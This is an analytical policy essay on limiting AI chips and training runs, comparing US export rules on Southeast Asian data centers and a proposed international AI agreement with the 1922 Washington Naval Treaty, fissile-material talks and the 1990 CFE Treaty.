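The exemption most likely to cause trouble is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which videos or products to show a user. A data center needs no licence if Chinese companies use its chips only for this and the supplier files a report with BIS. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk thinks the company is probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance needs many chips to recommend videos, but it also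 trains large AI models, and the same chips can do both.

BIS would have to check what the chips are being used for, but the rule contains nothing like the inspections in the MIRI draft. It relies on suppliers to question their customers. If a data center operator can't or won't say who its customers are, that is a red flag, and the supplier must assume that a licence is necessary unless it can resolve the doubt. This gives the operator a reason to disclose its customers, but the supplier will learn only what the operator tells it, and both earn money from the sale.

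Intermediaries have already brought chips to Chinese users despite the older rules. American authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Chinese companies can also apparently still rent chips located in the United States, because the rule covers exports. ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this point.

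Political support for enforcing the rule is also uncertain. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is very unusual, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written itself. BIS must review the licences and punish violations, but it may therefore not be very committed to the policy. ChinaTalk reported that, a week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had stepped down during an unresolved scandal over chip diversion. ChinaTalk considered enforcement "up in the air".

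Early signs suggested that companies took the pressure seriously. In early November, before the rule existed, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese company Tencent after US officials raised concerns. On November 19, the House of Representatives disclosed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200s in their own data centers in Southeast Asia. BIS had returned the applications without acting on them. Approval would have roughly doubled the capacity available to Chinese companies abroad.

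The comment period ends on January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing providers, so operators may have to apply without knowing whether BIS will change the rule.

### The Diffusion Rule's rising threshold

The November rule also removed what remained of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. That rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, and controlled the export of some AI models' weights for the first time. Companies generally had until May 15, 2025 to comply, four months after the rule took effect, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). That month BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

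The control on weights covered only advanced closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Its threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. The reasoning was that stopping a company from exporting a closed model achieves little if anyone abroad can download an equally good one.

Suppose the threshold starts at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer then publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The threshold rises to that level, so a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP no longer needs an export licence. A rising threshold never brings existing models under new controls. It releases older models as open models overtake them, so nobody has to decide whether to grandfather them.

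This works when the aim is to keep an advantage over a rival, because a capability that everyone has gives no advantage. It would be the wrong rule for an agreement meant to keep dangerous models from existing. If a published model could help someone make a biological weapon, the rule would raise the threshold when the parties had most reason to lower it. They could still apply a version of the rule to models they have already found to be safe. Once such a model is public, there is no reason to restrict the use of older, less capable closed models.

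The November rule has no equivalent for chips. Its threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy each year without a licence, and the rule does not adjust it as hardware or algorithms improve. BIS has also removed the control on model weights, so American export policy for AI now depends almost entirely on controls on chips.

### What a grace period buys and what notice costs

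Ninety days is a long time for a large stock of chips. If all 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents spent the grace period on training, at half their peak speed, they could do

1.2 × 10^6 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 9 × 10^27 FLOP,

which is enough for about 90 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. In reality many of the chips are busy serving users, and no single company controls them all. But a Chinese developer that expects to lose its rented chips in February has every reason to move its next big training run forward. A treaty could prevent this by stopping large training runs on the first day and using the grace period only to let other work wind down.

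The time does help everyone else. Customers who run ordinary services on rented chips can move them, BIS can learn what exists before it decides what to allow, and operators can look for other tenants. A data center that loses its Chinese customers still owns working chips it can try to rent to others, so restricting their use costs much less than destroying them. Operators and their lenders may still lose money. Dechert warns lenders that licensing problems may reduce both a data center's revenue and the value of the hardware it has pledged as collateral, and a site in Johor may not easily find new tenants for hundreds of thousands of chips.

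Advance notice weakens a rule more when the rule covers only new shipments. At the recent pace of building in Johor and Batam, three months' notice would let buyers install another 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 420,000 if they doubled the pace. The rule would never cover any of these chips. The H20 notices avoided this by giving buyers no date to buy ahead of, though at the suppliers' expense.

Capacity grew quickly during the year or so when the November rule was expected, but Chinese demand for computing power was growing anyway, so this doesn't prove that anyone was racing to build ahead of the rule. The rule also gives less reward for racing, because a data center finished in October 2026 needs a licence to keep serving Chinese customers, just as an older one does. Its owner gained at most a few months of use. Oracle's cancelled lease suggests that the prospect of a rule can even discourage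 companies from signing long contracts.

Governments negotiating a treaty can hardly surprise chip owners the way the US government surprised Nvidia in April 2025, because talks take months or years and the likely limits would leak, giving buyers time to stock up. The parties could also move equipment out of reach before anyone counts it, as the Soviet Union did with tanks before the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Buying early gains little if the limits apply to the use of all chips, old and new. Enforcing such limits requires inspectors who can find the chips and check their use, which the MIRI draft would provide for by bringing the chips into declared facilities. BIS has no such inspectors in Johor, and it can influence the data centers there mainly because they will want to buy more American chips.

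## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922: ships kept by name

The Washington Naval Treaty required the consent of every country it limited, unlike US restrictions on chips bound for China. The five largest naval powers, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, met in Washington in November 1921 to negotiate the limits. They signed the treaty on February 6, 1922, and it entered into force in August 1923. It mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, the most heavily armed warships of the time.

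### Two limits, both below what existed

The treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), barred each party from building or acquiring a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons. It also limited the total tonnage a navy could reach through replacement ships to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

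The treaty's limit on the size of each ship resembles a cap on a single training run, and its limit on total tonnage resembles a cap on the chips a country may hold. A navy at the American ceiling could have fifteen ships of the largest permitted size. Similarly, a cap on chips limits how much training a country can do in a year, and a cap on each training run limits how much of that training can go into one model.

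Both limits were below what the powers had or were building. The British battlecruiser Hood weighed 41,200 tons, and the fifteen capital ships under construction in the United States would have averaged the same weight. On the opening day of the conference, Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, proposed scrapping all fifteen, along with many older ships. The table gives the proposal's figures in tons, from Harding and Hughes (1921), in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*.

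| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap or cancel new ships | 618,000 | 172,000 | 289,000 |
| Scrap older ships | 228,000 | 411,000 | 160,000 |
| Keep | 501,000 | 604,000 | 300,000 |

Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922) describes this as more than half of the three countries' capital-ship tonnage, built or under construction. But about 57% of the tonnage to be scrapped was new ships, most of them unfinished, and Hughes counted the unfinished ships at the weight they would have had when complete.

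Britain gave up less than it appeared to. According to the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain had formalised its orders for four new battlecruisers a few weeks before the conference only to have something to bargain away, and the Treasury never intended to pay for them. The proposal's list of older British ships also included some that Britain had already scrapped. A government preparing for talks on AI could similarly announce data centers it doesn't mean to build, then offer to cancel them. Negotiators would do better to start from chips that inspectors can count.

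The United States gave up more. It had already spent $332 million on its fifteen new ships, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* (Salmond, 1922), the official report of New Zealand's delegate.

### What the treaty did with existing ships

The final treaty names the 70 capital ships that the countries could keep: 22 for Britain, 18 for the United States, and ten each for Japan, France and Italy. The United States, Britain and Japan had to dispose of every other capital ship, finished or not, with a few exceptions. France and Italy didn't have to scrap any ships immediately.

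A list of names avoids much of the trouble with cut-off dates. The MIRI draft protects models "created" before it enters into force, so parties could dispute whether a half-finished training run counts. The naval treaty named the ships each government could keep, so a government could not protect another ship by rushing to finish it.

Countries had to dispose of unlisted ships in two stages. Within six months of the treaty's entry into force, they had to remove or destroy the guns, ammunition, torpedoes, radio and aiming instruments, and either the engines or both the conning tower and the side armour. Within eighteen months, they had to sink each ship, break it up, or convert it into a gunnery target. Breaking up meant removing or destroying all the machinery, boilers, armour and outer plating.

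The same order would suit AI chips. An owner could quickly disconnect them and remove the networking equipment, then have more time to destroy them under supervision. The naval treaty provided for no inspectors, but other governments could see whether a battleship had lost its guns, whereas deleting a model leaves no visible sign.

The ships on the list could stay until they were due for replacement, normally twenty years after completion. With a few exceptions, no country could start building a replacement until November 1931, and it had to scrap older ships as the new ones entered service. The navies were therefore due to reach the totals of 525,000 and 315,000 tons in 1942. Until then Britain could have 558,950 tons, about 6% above its ceiling, and France started about 24% above its own. The treaty thus combined grandfathering with phased retirement.

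The treaty also restricted upgrades. A country could add up to 3,000 tons to a listed ship, but only for protection against aircraft and submarines. It generally couldn't fit bigger guns or thicker side armour, although France and Italy had more freedom. The allowance was about 9% of the maximum size of a new ship. The MIRI draft similarly limits further training of an old model to 10% of its training cap, but would let developers use that training for almost any purpose. An AI treaty could instead follow the naval treaty and restrict the purpose, permitting training that makes an old model refuse dangerous requests and forbidding training that makes it more capable, though inspectors would find that distinction harder to check than the thickness of a ship's armour.

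The treaty also let each country convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, while other carriers were limited to 27,000. The stated reason was to save money. The United States converted Lexington and Saratoga, and Japan converted Akagi and Kaga, both of which took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The conversions saved money, but they also helped build up the type of ship that would make battleships obsolete. Negotiators who let owners move chips from training to a use that seems safer should therefore limit that use too, and review the limit as the technology changes.

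### Hood: an exemption from the size limit

Hood was 6,200 tons over the new limit, as The Spectator (1921) reported within a week of Hughes's speech. Britain could keep the ship because the limit applied to building or acquiring ships, and because Hood was on the list by name. The MIRI draft would protect old models in a similar way.

The exemption was valuable because no other country could build a ship that big. Salmond expected Hood and two new British ships to be the largest and most powerful warships in the world. But Hood was designed before the British and German fleets fought at Jutland in 1916, a battle from which navies learned a great deal about protecting their ships. British engineers changed the design afterwards, but Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, said they would have built a different ship if they had started after the battle.

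An old model above a cap would probably lose its advantage over time in much the same way, as developers learned to build better models within the limit. Hood sank in 1941 while fighting German ships, but the treaty had expired by then, and the treaty's restrictions on upgrades were at most one reason for the ship's weaknesses.

Hood caused little trouble in the negotiations because the American proposal included it from the beginning, so the other governments could take it into account when they decided whether the whole package was fair. Mutsu was much more difficult because Japan asked to keep it after Hughes had announced his figures.

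### Mutsu: one exemption and four more ships

Hughes put Mutsu, a new Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons, on the scrap list as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. But Japan had commissioned it on October 24, 1921, nineteen days before the conference opened, and Japanese newspapers argued that it should count as an existing ship. Schoolchildren had donated money towards building it, and Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, would not give it up.

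Hughes's plan left each of the three leading navies with one very recent ship: Maryland for the United States, Hood for Britain and Nagato for Japan. Keeping Mutsu would give Japan two. The governments had broadly accepted a ratio of 5:5:3 for American, British and Japanese naval strength, so Hughes told Katō and Balfour that if Japan kept Mutsu, the United States and Britain would have to build more ships.

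Japan offered to scrap an older battleship, Settsu, in exchange. The swap raised Japan's total by only about 1,600 tons on the published figures. But Hughes thought tonnage didn't capture the difference in quality, according to the official statement in *Smaller Navies* (Taranaki Daily News, 1921). The delegates therefore also counted "post-Jutland" ships, which were designed with the lessons of that battle in mind. An AI agreement that counts only FLOP would similarly miss improvements in algorithms.

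Hughes first suggested that the United States finish two battleships already under construction. Balfour objected that Britain had nothing comparable and asked to build two of its new battlecruisers, which were well over 35,000 tons. Katō was willing to agree, but Hughes was not. After another day of bargaining, Balfour accepted two new ships within the size limit and agreed to scrap four older ones once the new ones were complete. The table gives the final terms.

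| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships added | Colorado and West Virginia, 32,600 tons each | Two new ships, up to 35,000 tons each | Mutsu, 33,800 tons |
| Ships given up in return | North Dakota and Delaware | Thunderer, King George V, Ajax and Centurion | Settsu |
| Change in total tonnage | +25,200 | −21,500 | about +1,600 |
| Post-Jutland ships afterwards | 3 | 3, counting Hood | 2 |

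Japan had two post-Jutland ships, so a strict 5:5:3 ratio would have given the other two countries 3.3 each, and three was as close as they could get without exceeding it. However, sparing Mutsu had led to four more ships with a combined weight of 135,200 tons, exactly four times Mutsu's own.

The three countries offset this by scrapping seven older ships, so their total tonnage hardly changed, but their fleets became more modern. Britain started two capital ships during a planned ten-year break in construction. Salmond was pleased, because the original plan would have given Britain no right to build them. He also thought Japan's wish to keep its newest ship was reasonable.

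The compromise was probably worth it, since the alternative may have been no treaty and many more new ships. But the exemption allowed far more ships than it first appeared to, because the ratio let the countries with larger shares each claim more than one ship for every ship that Japan kept.

### What the treaty achieved, and why Japan left

By Salmond's count, the treaty removed 30 American, 20 British and 18 Japanese capital ships from fleets or building programs. Other counts differ by a few ships, partly because they treat converted ships differently. Japan's schedule, for example, lists 16 ships for scrapping and lets Japan keep two more for non-combat purposes. Time reported that the US Navy had scrapped and sold the ships on its list within the eighteen months allowed.

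The treaty ended the race to build battleships for more than a decade, partly because all three leading powers wanted to spend less on their navies. An AI agreement might lack this advantage, since developers and governments expect large profits from bigger models, whereas battleships made no profit.

Construction moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. Cruisers could not exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than 8 inches, but a country could build as many as it liked. Navies soon competed to build cruisers at exactly these limits, and a conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop them. The treaty set no limits on the number of submarines, destroyers or aircraft. Salmond warned in 1922 that it restricted battleships but left aircraft, the greatest threat to them, free to develop. If an AI agreement capped only large training runs, developers would similarly have a reason to spend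 money on many runs just below the cap, or on post-training and inference.

In 1930 the same powers met in London and agreed to further cuts. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, names more capital ships for disposal and lets the parties keep the rest for the duration of the agreement. The owners had 18 months to make some of the named ships unfit for war and 30 months to scrap them. A place on the 1922 list therefore didn't protect a ship from later cuts. The MIRI draft has no such procedure for a model that exceeds the cap once it is lowered, but the parties could add one by updating a list of permitted models at each review.

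The 5:5:3 ratio was unpopular in the Japanese navy from the beginning. The navy's planners wanted a fleet 70% as large as the American one, because they expected to fight the US Pacific and Atlantic fleets one after the other. If the American navy had a strength of 10, divided equally between the two oceans, a Japanese navy of 7 would have an advantage of 7 to 5 in the first battle. The treaty ratio allowed Japan only 6, which would reduce the advantage to 6 to 5.

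Katō accepted the lower ratio because he thought Japan would lose a shipbuilding race against the United States. He recognised that the treaty would shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The Americans and British also promised not to build new bases on many of their Pacific islands. But Katō's opponents in the navy never accepted his reasoning, and they gained influence as Japanese politics became more militaristic. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the treaty. One country's notice ended it for everyone, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

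Japan left partly because of the ratio, which had turned the balance of 1921 into a lasting rule that many Japanese officers considered a humiliation. Japan's government was also by then pursuing expansion in China, which the other powers would not have accepted under any naval formula. An AI agreement that permanently fixed each country's share of chips could cause similar resentment. Regular reviews of the shares might reduce it, but they would also give every country repeated chances to demand more.

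### The talks on fissile material

Governments have had much less success banning the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for nuclear weapons. In 1995 the Canadian diplomat Gerald Shannon reported to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that its members were ready to negotiate a ban. They disagreed about whether it should cover the material they already had, so his report left that question open for any country to raise during the talks. The Conference decides by consensus, and more than thirty years later there is still no treaty.

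Pakistan has been the main obstacle to a ban on new production since 2009, arguing that such a ban alone would lock in India's larger stock. The United States and Russia each hold hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, while Pakistan has only a few, so a freeze would restrict them far less. Pakistan's objection is reasonable, but delay also benefits it. Suppose one country has 1,000 kilograms, its rival has 400, and each produces another 50 a year. A freeze now would leave the first country with 2.5 times as much as the second. After ten years of delay, the stocks would be 1,500 and 900, and the first country would have only 1.7 times as much, though the gap would still be 600 kilograms.

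Including existing stocks would answer Pakistan's objection, but governments with large stocks would have to disclose them and perhaps give some up. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm how much material a country had produced decades earlier. The Washington negotiations, by contrast, covered existing ships, and everyone knew roughly how many there were. Hughes offered to scrap almost twice as much American tonnage as he asked Japan to scrap.

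### What this means for countries with unequal AI

Suppose country A has 10 million H100-equivalents and country B has 3 million. If they only stop adding chips, A stays 7 million ahead. If both give up half, the ratio stays the same but the gap falls to 3.5 million. If A cuts to 5 million and B keeps its 3 million, the result is the Washington ratio of 5:3. B would prefer the last option, but A might accept it only if it badly wanted an agreement.

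Country B's answer also depends on what it expects without a deal. Katō thought Japan would fall further behind, so he had good reason to accept an unequal limit early. A country that expects to catch up has more reason to delay, as Pakistan does. An offer to a country that is catching up therefore probably has to include cuts in the leader's existing chips, while a country that is falling behind might accept a freeze.

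A list of names would work better for models than for chips. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models were above the MIRI draft's training cap, which is close to the number of ships on the Washington list (70). Negotiators could discuss the models one by one and record a fingerprint of each. They could hardly do this for millions of chips, so a total for each country makes more sense there, as it did for naval tonnage.

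But negotiators should be careful about compensating for an exempted model the way Hughes compensated for Mutsu. If country A trains two new models because country B kept one above the cap, the agreement has led to two additional powerful models. A could offer to delete some old models in return, as Britain scrapped four old ships, but B could not verify that no copies survived. Giving A supervised access to B's model would be safer. Access would not satisfy a country that wanted its own model for military use, but it would avoid another large training run.

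## The CFE Treaty of 1990: reducing tanks and aircraft to a ceiling

The Washington treaty named every battleship a navy could keep. Naming individual tanks would have been impractical in Europe at the end of the Cold War, so the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set numerical limits and let each country choose what to give up. Sixteen NATO members and six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with Eastern European states, signed it in Paris on November 19, 1990. The treaty covered their land from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains and was meant to make a surprise attack or a large offensive impossible.

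Each group could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. According to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists, no single country could have more than about a third of the two groups' combined limit in each category, which for tanks meant 13,300.

The limits for active units were lower, at 16,500 tanks, 17,000 artillery pieces and 27,300 armoured vehicles per group. The remaining ground equipment had to go into storage sites with a fence at least 1.5 metres high and no more than three gates. Apart from a few items out for repair, a country had to give 42 days' notice before removing anything, and each group could have at most 550 stored tanks out at a time.

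An AI agreement could similarly let owners keep some chips switched off at a guarded site. But requiring notice before the chips are switched back on would achieve little by itself, because a large cluster could exceed the MIRI draft's training cap within hours. Inspectors would also need a physical obstacle to restarting the chips, such as having the networking equipment stored elsewhere.

### How much each side had to remove

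The treaty calls the amount a country must remove its reduction liability. For each category, the liability had to be at least

L = H − M

where H is the country's declared holdings and M is the maximum it has told the others it will keep. H is the number at signature or at entry into force, whichever is greater. The maximums of all countries in a group had to fit under the group's ceiling.

The Eastern group declared 33,191 tanks, so its liability was 33,191 − 20,000 = 13,191. The table gives the other figures from *Reduction Years*, published by the Federation of American Scientists.

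| | Ceiling per group | Eastern holdings | Eastern liability | NATO holdings | NATO liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 25,091 | 5,949 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 34,453 | 4,631 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 20,620 | 2,334 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,939 | 0 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,736 | 0 |

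The East had to remove 34,665 items and NATO 12,914. NATO had to remove 858 more tanks than the formula gives for the whole group, because its members chose national maximums that added up to less than 20,000. They could do this since most of what NATO had to remove was East German equipment that came with German reunification.

Two rules blocked easy ways to cheat. Because H was the greater of two counts, a country couldn't lower its liability by moving tanks out of the area between signature and entry into force. Only equipment that a country had declared in the area at signature counted towards its reductions, so it couldn't bring in scrap from elsewhere and destroy that instead. An AI agreement would need the same rule to stop an owner from buying broken chips abroad and handing them to inspectors instead of its own.

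### The timetable and the methods

Countries began applying the treaty on July 17, 1992, although it didn't enter into force until that November. Each had 30 days to announce how much equipment it had to cut. For the first 120 days, inspectors concentrated on checking declared holdings, and a country could destroy equipment at no more than two sites at once. After that, the limit rose to 20 sites.

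Each country had to remove at least 25% of its liability within 16 months of July 1992, 60% within 28 months and all of it within 40 months. These deadlines fell one, two and three years after the initial inspections. The Soviet Union's original liability of 7,575 tanks would have meant removing 1,894 by the first deadline, a total of 4,545 by the second and the rest by the third. The percentages applied to each category separately, so a country couldn't put off cutting its aircraft by scrapping extra tanks.

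The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment*, also published by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out several ways to destroy a tank. A country could cut the gun tube within 100 millimetres of the breech, disable the breech, and cut sections out of the hull and turret opening. It could also use explosives, crush the hull and turret until each was at least 20% narrower, or drop a wrecking ball on the tank until the hull cracked in three places. The country had to bring the hull, turret and main gun together, but could keep other parts.

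There were alternatives to destruction, most of them with tight limits:

| Method | Limit for each country |
|---|---|
| Converting tanks to civilian use | 5.7% of its maximum, up to 750, or 150 if that is more |
| Converting armoured vehicles to civilian use | 15% of its maximum, up to 3,000, or 150 if that is more |
| Static display, such as in a museum | 1% of its maximum in each category, or eight items if that is more |
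| Tanks or armoured vehicles as ground targets | 2.5% of its maximum |
| Aircraft or helicopters for training on the ground | 5% of its maximum |
| Accidental destruction | 1.5% of its maximum in each category |

A country could convert a tank into a bulldozer, a crane or a fire engine, but it had to remove the turret and cut away part of the armour. It had to announce the conversion at least 15 days ahead, giving the number and types of vehicles. Other treaty members could send inspectors to watch reductions, and the host had no right to refuse them. An *Article-by-Article Analysis*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that these inspections had no quota.

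### The same timetable for AI chips

A party with 2 million H100-equivalents that accepts a ceiling of 1.2 million would have a reduction liability of 800,000. Under the CFE timetable, it would have to remove 200,000 within 16 months, 480,000 in total within 28 months and all 800,000 within 40 months. At the 2025 price in the MIRI draft, those 800,000 chips would cost about $25 billion.

The next table shows what the remaining chips could do. The fourth column assumes that they all work on one training run at the speed in the MIRI draft. This is unrealistic for chips in many separate data centers, but it gives a lower limit on the training time. The last column assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

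| Months | Total removed | H100-equivalents left | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP | Chips needed at the start for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000,000 | 14 hours | 2 million |
| 16 | 200,000 | 1,800,000 | 16 hours | 7.8 million |
| 28 | 480,000 | 1,520,000 | 18 hours | 20 million |
| 40 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 | 23 hours | 47 million |

So a party could comply fully, give up 40% of its chips, and finish with a stock 23 times as useful for training as the one it started with. A 40% cut offsets less than six months of algorithmic progress at this rate. To keep the stock from becoming more useful, the parties would have to lower the ceiling to about 51,000 by month 40.

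The CFE negotiators didn't have this problem, because a stock of tanks doesn't become 39 times as effective in 40 months. They were also worried about invasion, which takes thousands of tanks. If the danger from AI is a single forbidden training run, 1.2 million chips are more than enough to carry it out, so a ceiling at that level would still require inspectors to check how owners use the chips. The ceiling could be worth having anyway, because it would limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how far one country gets ahead of another.

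The unit also matters much more for chips. The treaty covered 24 types of tanks and 55 types of combat aircraft, by the Federation of American Scientists' count, and every tank counted as one, whatever its age. Suppose the 2 million H100-equivalents are a mixture of three generations. An older chip, roughly like Nvidia's A100 of 2020, does a third of the work of an H100, and a B300 does the work of 3.4 H100s, based on the thresholds in the American export rule.

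| | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Older chips | 900,000 | 300,000 |
| H100s | 1,020,000 | 1,020,000 |
| B300s | 200,000 | 680,000 |
| Total | 2,120,000 | 2,000,000 |

If the agreement demands a 40% cut in the number of chips, the owner must remove 848,000. It will choose the oldest, which provide only about 283,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% of its capacity. If the agreement demands a 40% cut in H100-equivalents, the owner must scrap all the older chips and 500,000 H100s, which together make up two-thirds of its chips. Counting capacity is clearly better here, though no single number can describe a chip completely. For example, speed alone may understate how useful a chip with a lot of memory is for running models.

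Even then, the owner would start with the chips it wants least. It could meet the first deadline with 600,000 older chips that use more electricity for the same work and may be close to failing. If chips lasted five years and the stock was spread evenly across ages, 800,000 H100-equivalents would wear out within two years anyway. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether worn-out chips count towards the liability and whether owners may replace them. The CFE treaty let a country count accidental losses towards its liability only up to 1.5% of its ceiling, which in this example would be 18,000 H100-equivalents.

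Converting equipment to civilian use would work less well for chips than for tanks. A tank without its turret can't easily be returned to combat, but a chip used for weather forecasting can be training a language model the next day. Chips are also much easier to hide. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 of these chips weigh roughly as much as 40 tanks. Spy satellites can see 40 tanks in a field, but they would have little chance of finding those servers in a warehouse.

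### What the parties had removed by 1995

By the deadline in November 1995, the parties had removed 47,424 items, or 95% of the required reductions, including 18,295 tanks and 2,096 combat aircraft (Wallner, 1997, *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*). Wallner counts 2,351 inspections up to that point, which found few serious problems. Other totals are higher, at more than 52,000 items and more than 4,000 inspections, though the inspection figure may cover a longer period.

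This is an impressive result for a treaty that lost one of its two main parties before it took effect. When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, eight of the new states had territory in the treaty area, and they had not agreed who owned which tanks. They divided the equipment in May 1992, but the liabilities they declared that December were 1,789 tanks short of the Soviet total. By November 1994 the gap was still 539 tanks. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war, declared no liability at all and wanted credit for equipment destroyed in battle, but the treaty did not allow this.

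An AI agreement could have a similar gap if a company that owed a reduction went bankrupt or sold its data centers. The simplest solution is to attach the liability to the chips, so that whoever buys them takes it on.

Money was another problem. Germany spent more than 100 million Deutschmarks on its reductions. Belarus stopped destroying equipment in February 1995, saying that it couldn't afford to continue and would rather sell the tanks. It resumed in October, after Germany had promised support and the first technical help had arrived, but too late to meet the deadline. Chips are cheap to shred, so cost would be less of an obstacle, but an owner would have even more reason to prefer selling them.

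Inspectors also argued with their hosts about where a site ended. In April 1993 an American team visiting a brigade in Belarus was given a map that left out parts of the base. Escorts refused to let the team into those parts, and Belarusian officials said that only the host could decide a site's boundaries. *Declared Site and Challenge Inspections Continue*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, says American teams reported similar disputes in Ukraine and the Czech Republic. Such disputes could also arise at a data center if the inspectors' map included one building but not the one next door. Negotiators could avoid some of them by defining a site as everything inside its outermost fence.

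### Equipment the Soviet Union moved before the count

The count at signature left out a large amount of Soviet equipment. The *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) acknowledges that, between January 1989 and the day of signature, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armoured vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. It gave about 20,800 of these 57,300 items to units in the east and kept the rest in storage or for repairs.

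The move was legal because no treaty existed yet. In Hansard (1991), a British minister called the stockpile "a cause for concern" but not illegal. The Soviet Union explained that it was cutting its forces and withdrawing from Eastern Europe. This was true, so some of the equipment would have left the area even without a treaty.

Still, the effect on the reductions was large. If all 57,300 items had stayed, the Eastern group would have had to cut about 92,000 of its roughly 170,500 items, or 54%. It actually had to cut 31%. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported a similar change, noting that the proposals at the start of the talks would have required the Warsaw Pact to cut its weapons in Europe by about 60%.

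The Soviet Union also left equipment inside the area out of its count. It had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry, coastal defence and strategic rocket forces, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), and claimed that the treaty didn't cover these forces. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, a US commentary on the dispute published by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that almost 5,500 items were still missing after corrections. The other 21 signatories rejected the Soviet claim, and the United States refused to ratify the treaty until Moscow gave way.

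They settled both matters in June 1991. The legally binding *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) limited Soviet naval infantry and coastal defence forces to their existing 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It also committed Moscow to cut its holdings by the same numbers, in addition to the reductions the treaty already required. These forces kept their equipment, but the Soviet total fell as if they had been counted from the start. The rocket forces could keep 1,701 armoured personnel carriers without offsetting cuts.

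Some of the compensation was minor. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, the Soviet Union only had to replace the seats on one side with ammunition racks, which turned them into a type that the treaty didn't limit.

Moscow promised that by the end of 1995 it would destroy or convert at least 14,500 items of equipment beyond the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved there. The promise was politically but not legally binding, and other countries could check it only from a distance, mainly by satellite. Russia, which inherited the promise, had fulfilled about a third of it by the deadline and complained about the cost. In May 1996 the other treaty members gave it until 2000. They also agreed that, under certain conditions, Russia could leave vehicles outside with their hatches and engine covers open until they rotted. *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, published by the Federation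 of American Scientists, reports that a Russian general had already argued that the weather had ruined the vehicles.

West of the Urals, where the duty was binding and inspectors could watch, the parties removed 95% of what the treaty required on time, while east of the Urals Russia removed only a third of what it had promised. Cost and the confusion after the Soviet collapse affected both areas, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of binding duties and inspection. It is still a good reason to avoid settling a dispute about missing chips with a promise that nobody can verify.

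An AI agreement should cover a party's chips wherever they are, including in countries that haven't joined, so that there is no equivalent of the land beyond the Urals. It could also count each party's chips as of a date before the talks began. The CFE treaty used the day of signature, by which time the Soviet Union had had almost two years to move equipment. An earlier date is feasible for chips because a few companies design and make most of the advanced ones, and their sales records would show roughly how many each country bought. Smuggled chips wouldn't appear in those records, but a party couldn't lower its official total just by moving servers abroad.

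### New tanks for allies, old ones for scrap

NATO countries kept much of their best equipment while still counting all of it. The treaty let a country make fewer reductions if an ally in the same group took over the obligation or had room under its own maximum. Suppose Germany has 100 modern tanks too many, and Turkey is exactly at its maximum with tanks from the 1950s. Germany gives the 100 tanks to Turkey, and Turkey scraps 100 old ones. NATO still loses 100 tanks, as the treaty requires, but it loses old tanks instead of modern ones.

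According to Wallner, Germany met a substantial part of its required reductions by selling or giving equipment to allies, and the United States also transferred newer weapons to them. Federation of American Scientists figures show that American holdings in the treaty area fell by 8,128 items by November 1995, partly because American forces were going home. Turkey's total holdings rose by 45 items, even though it had 400 fewer tanks.

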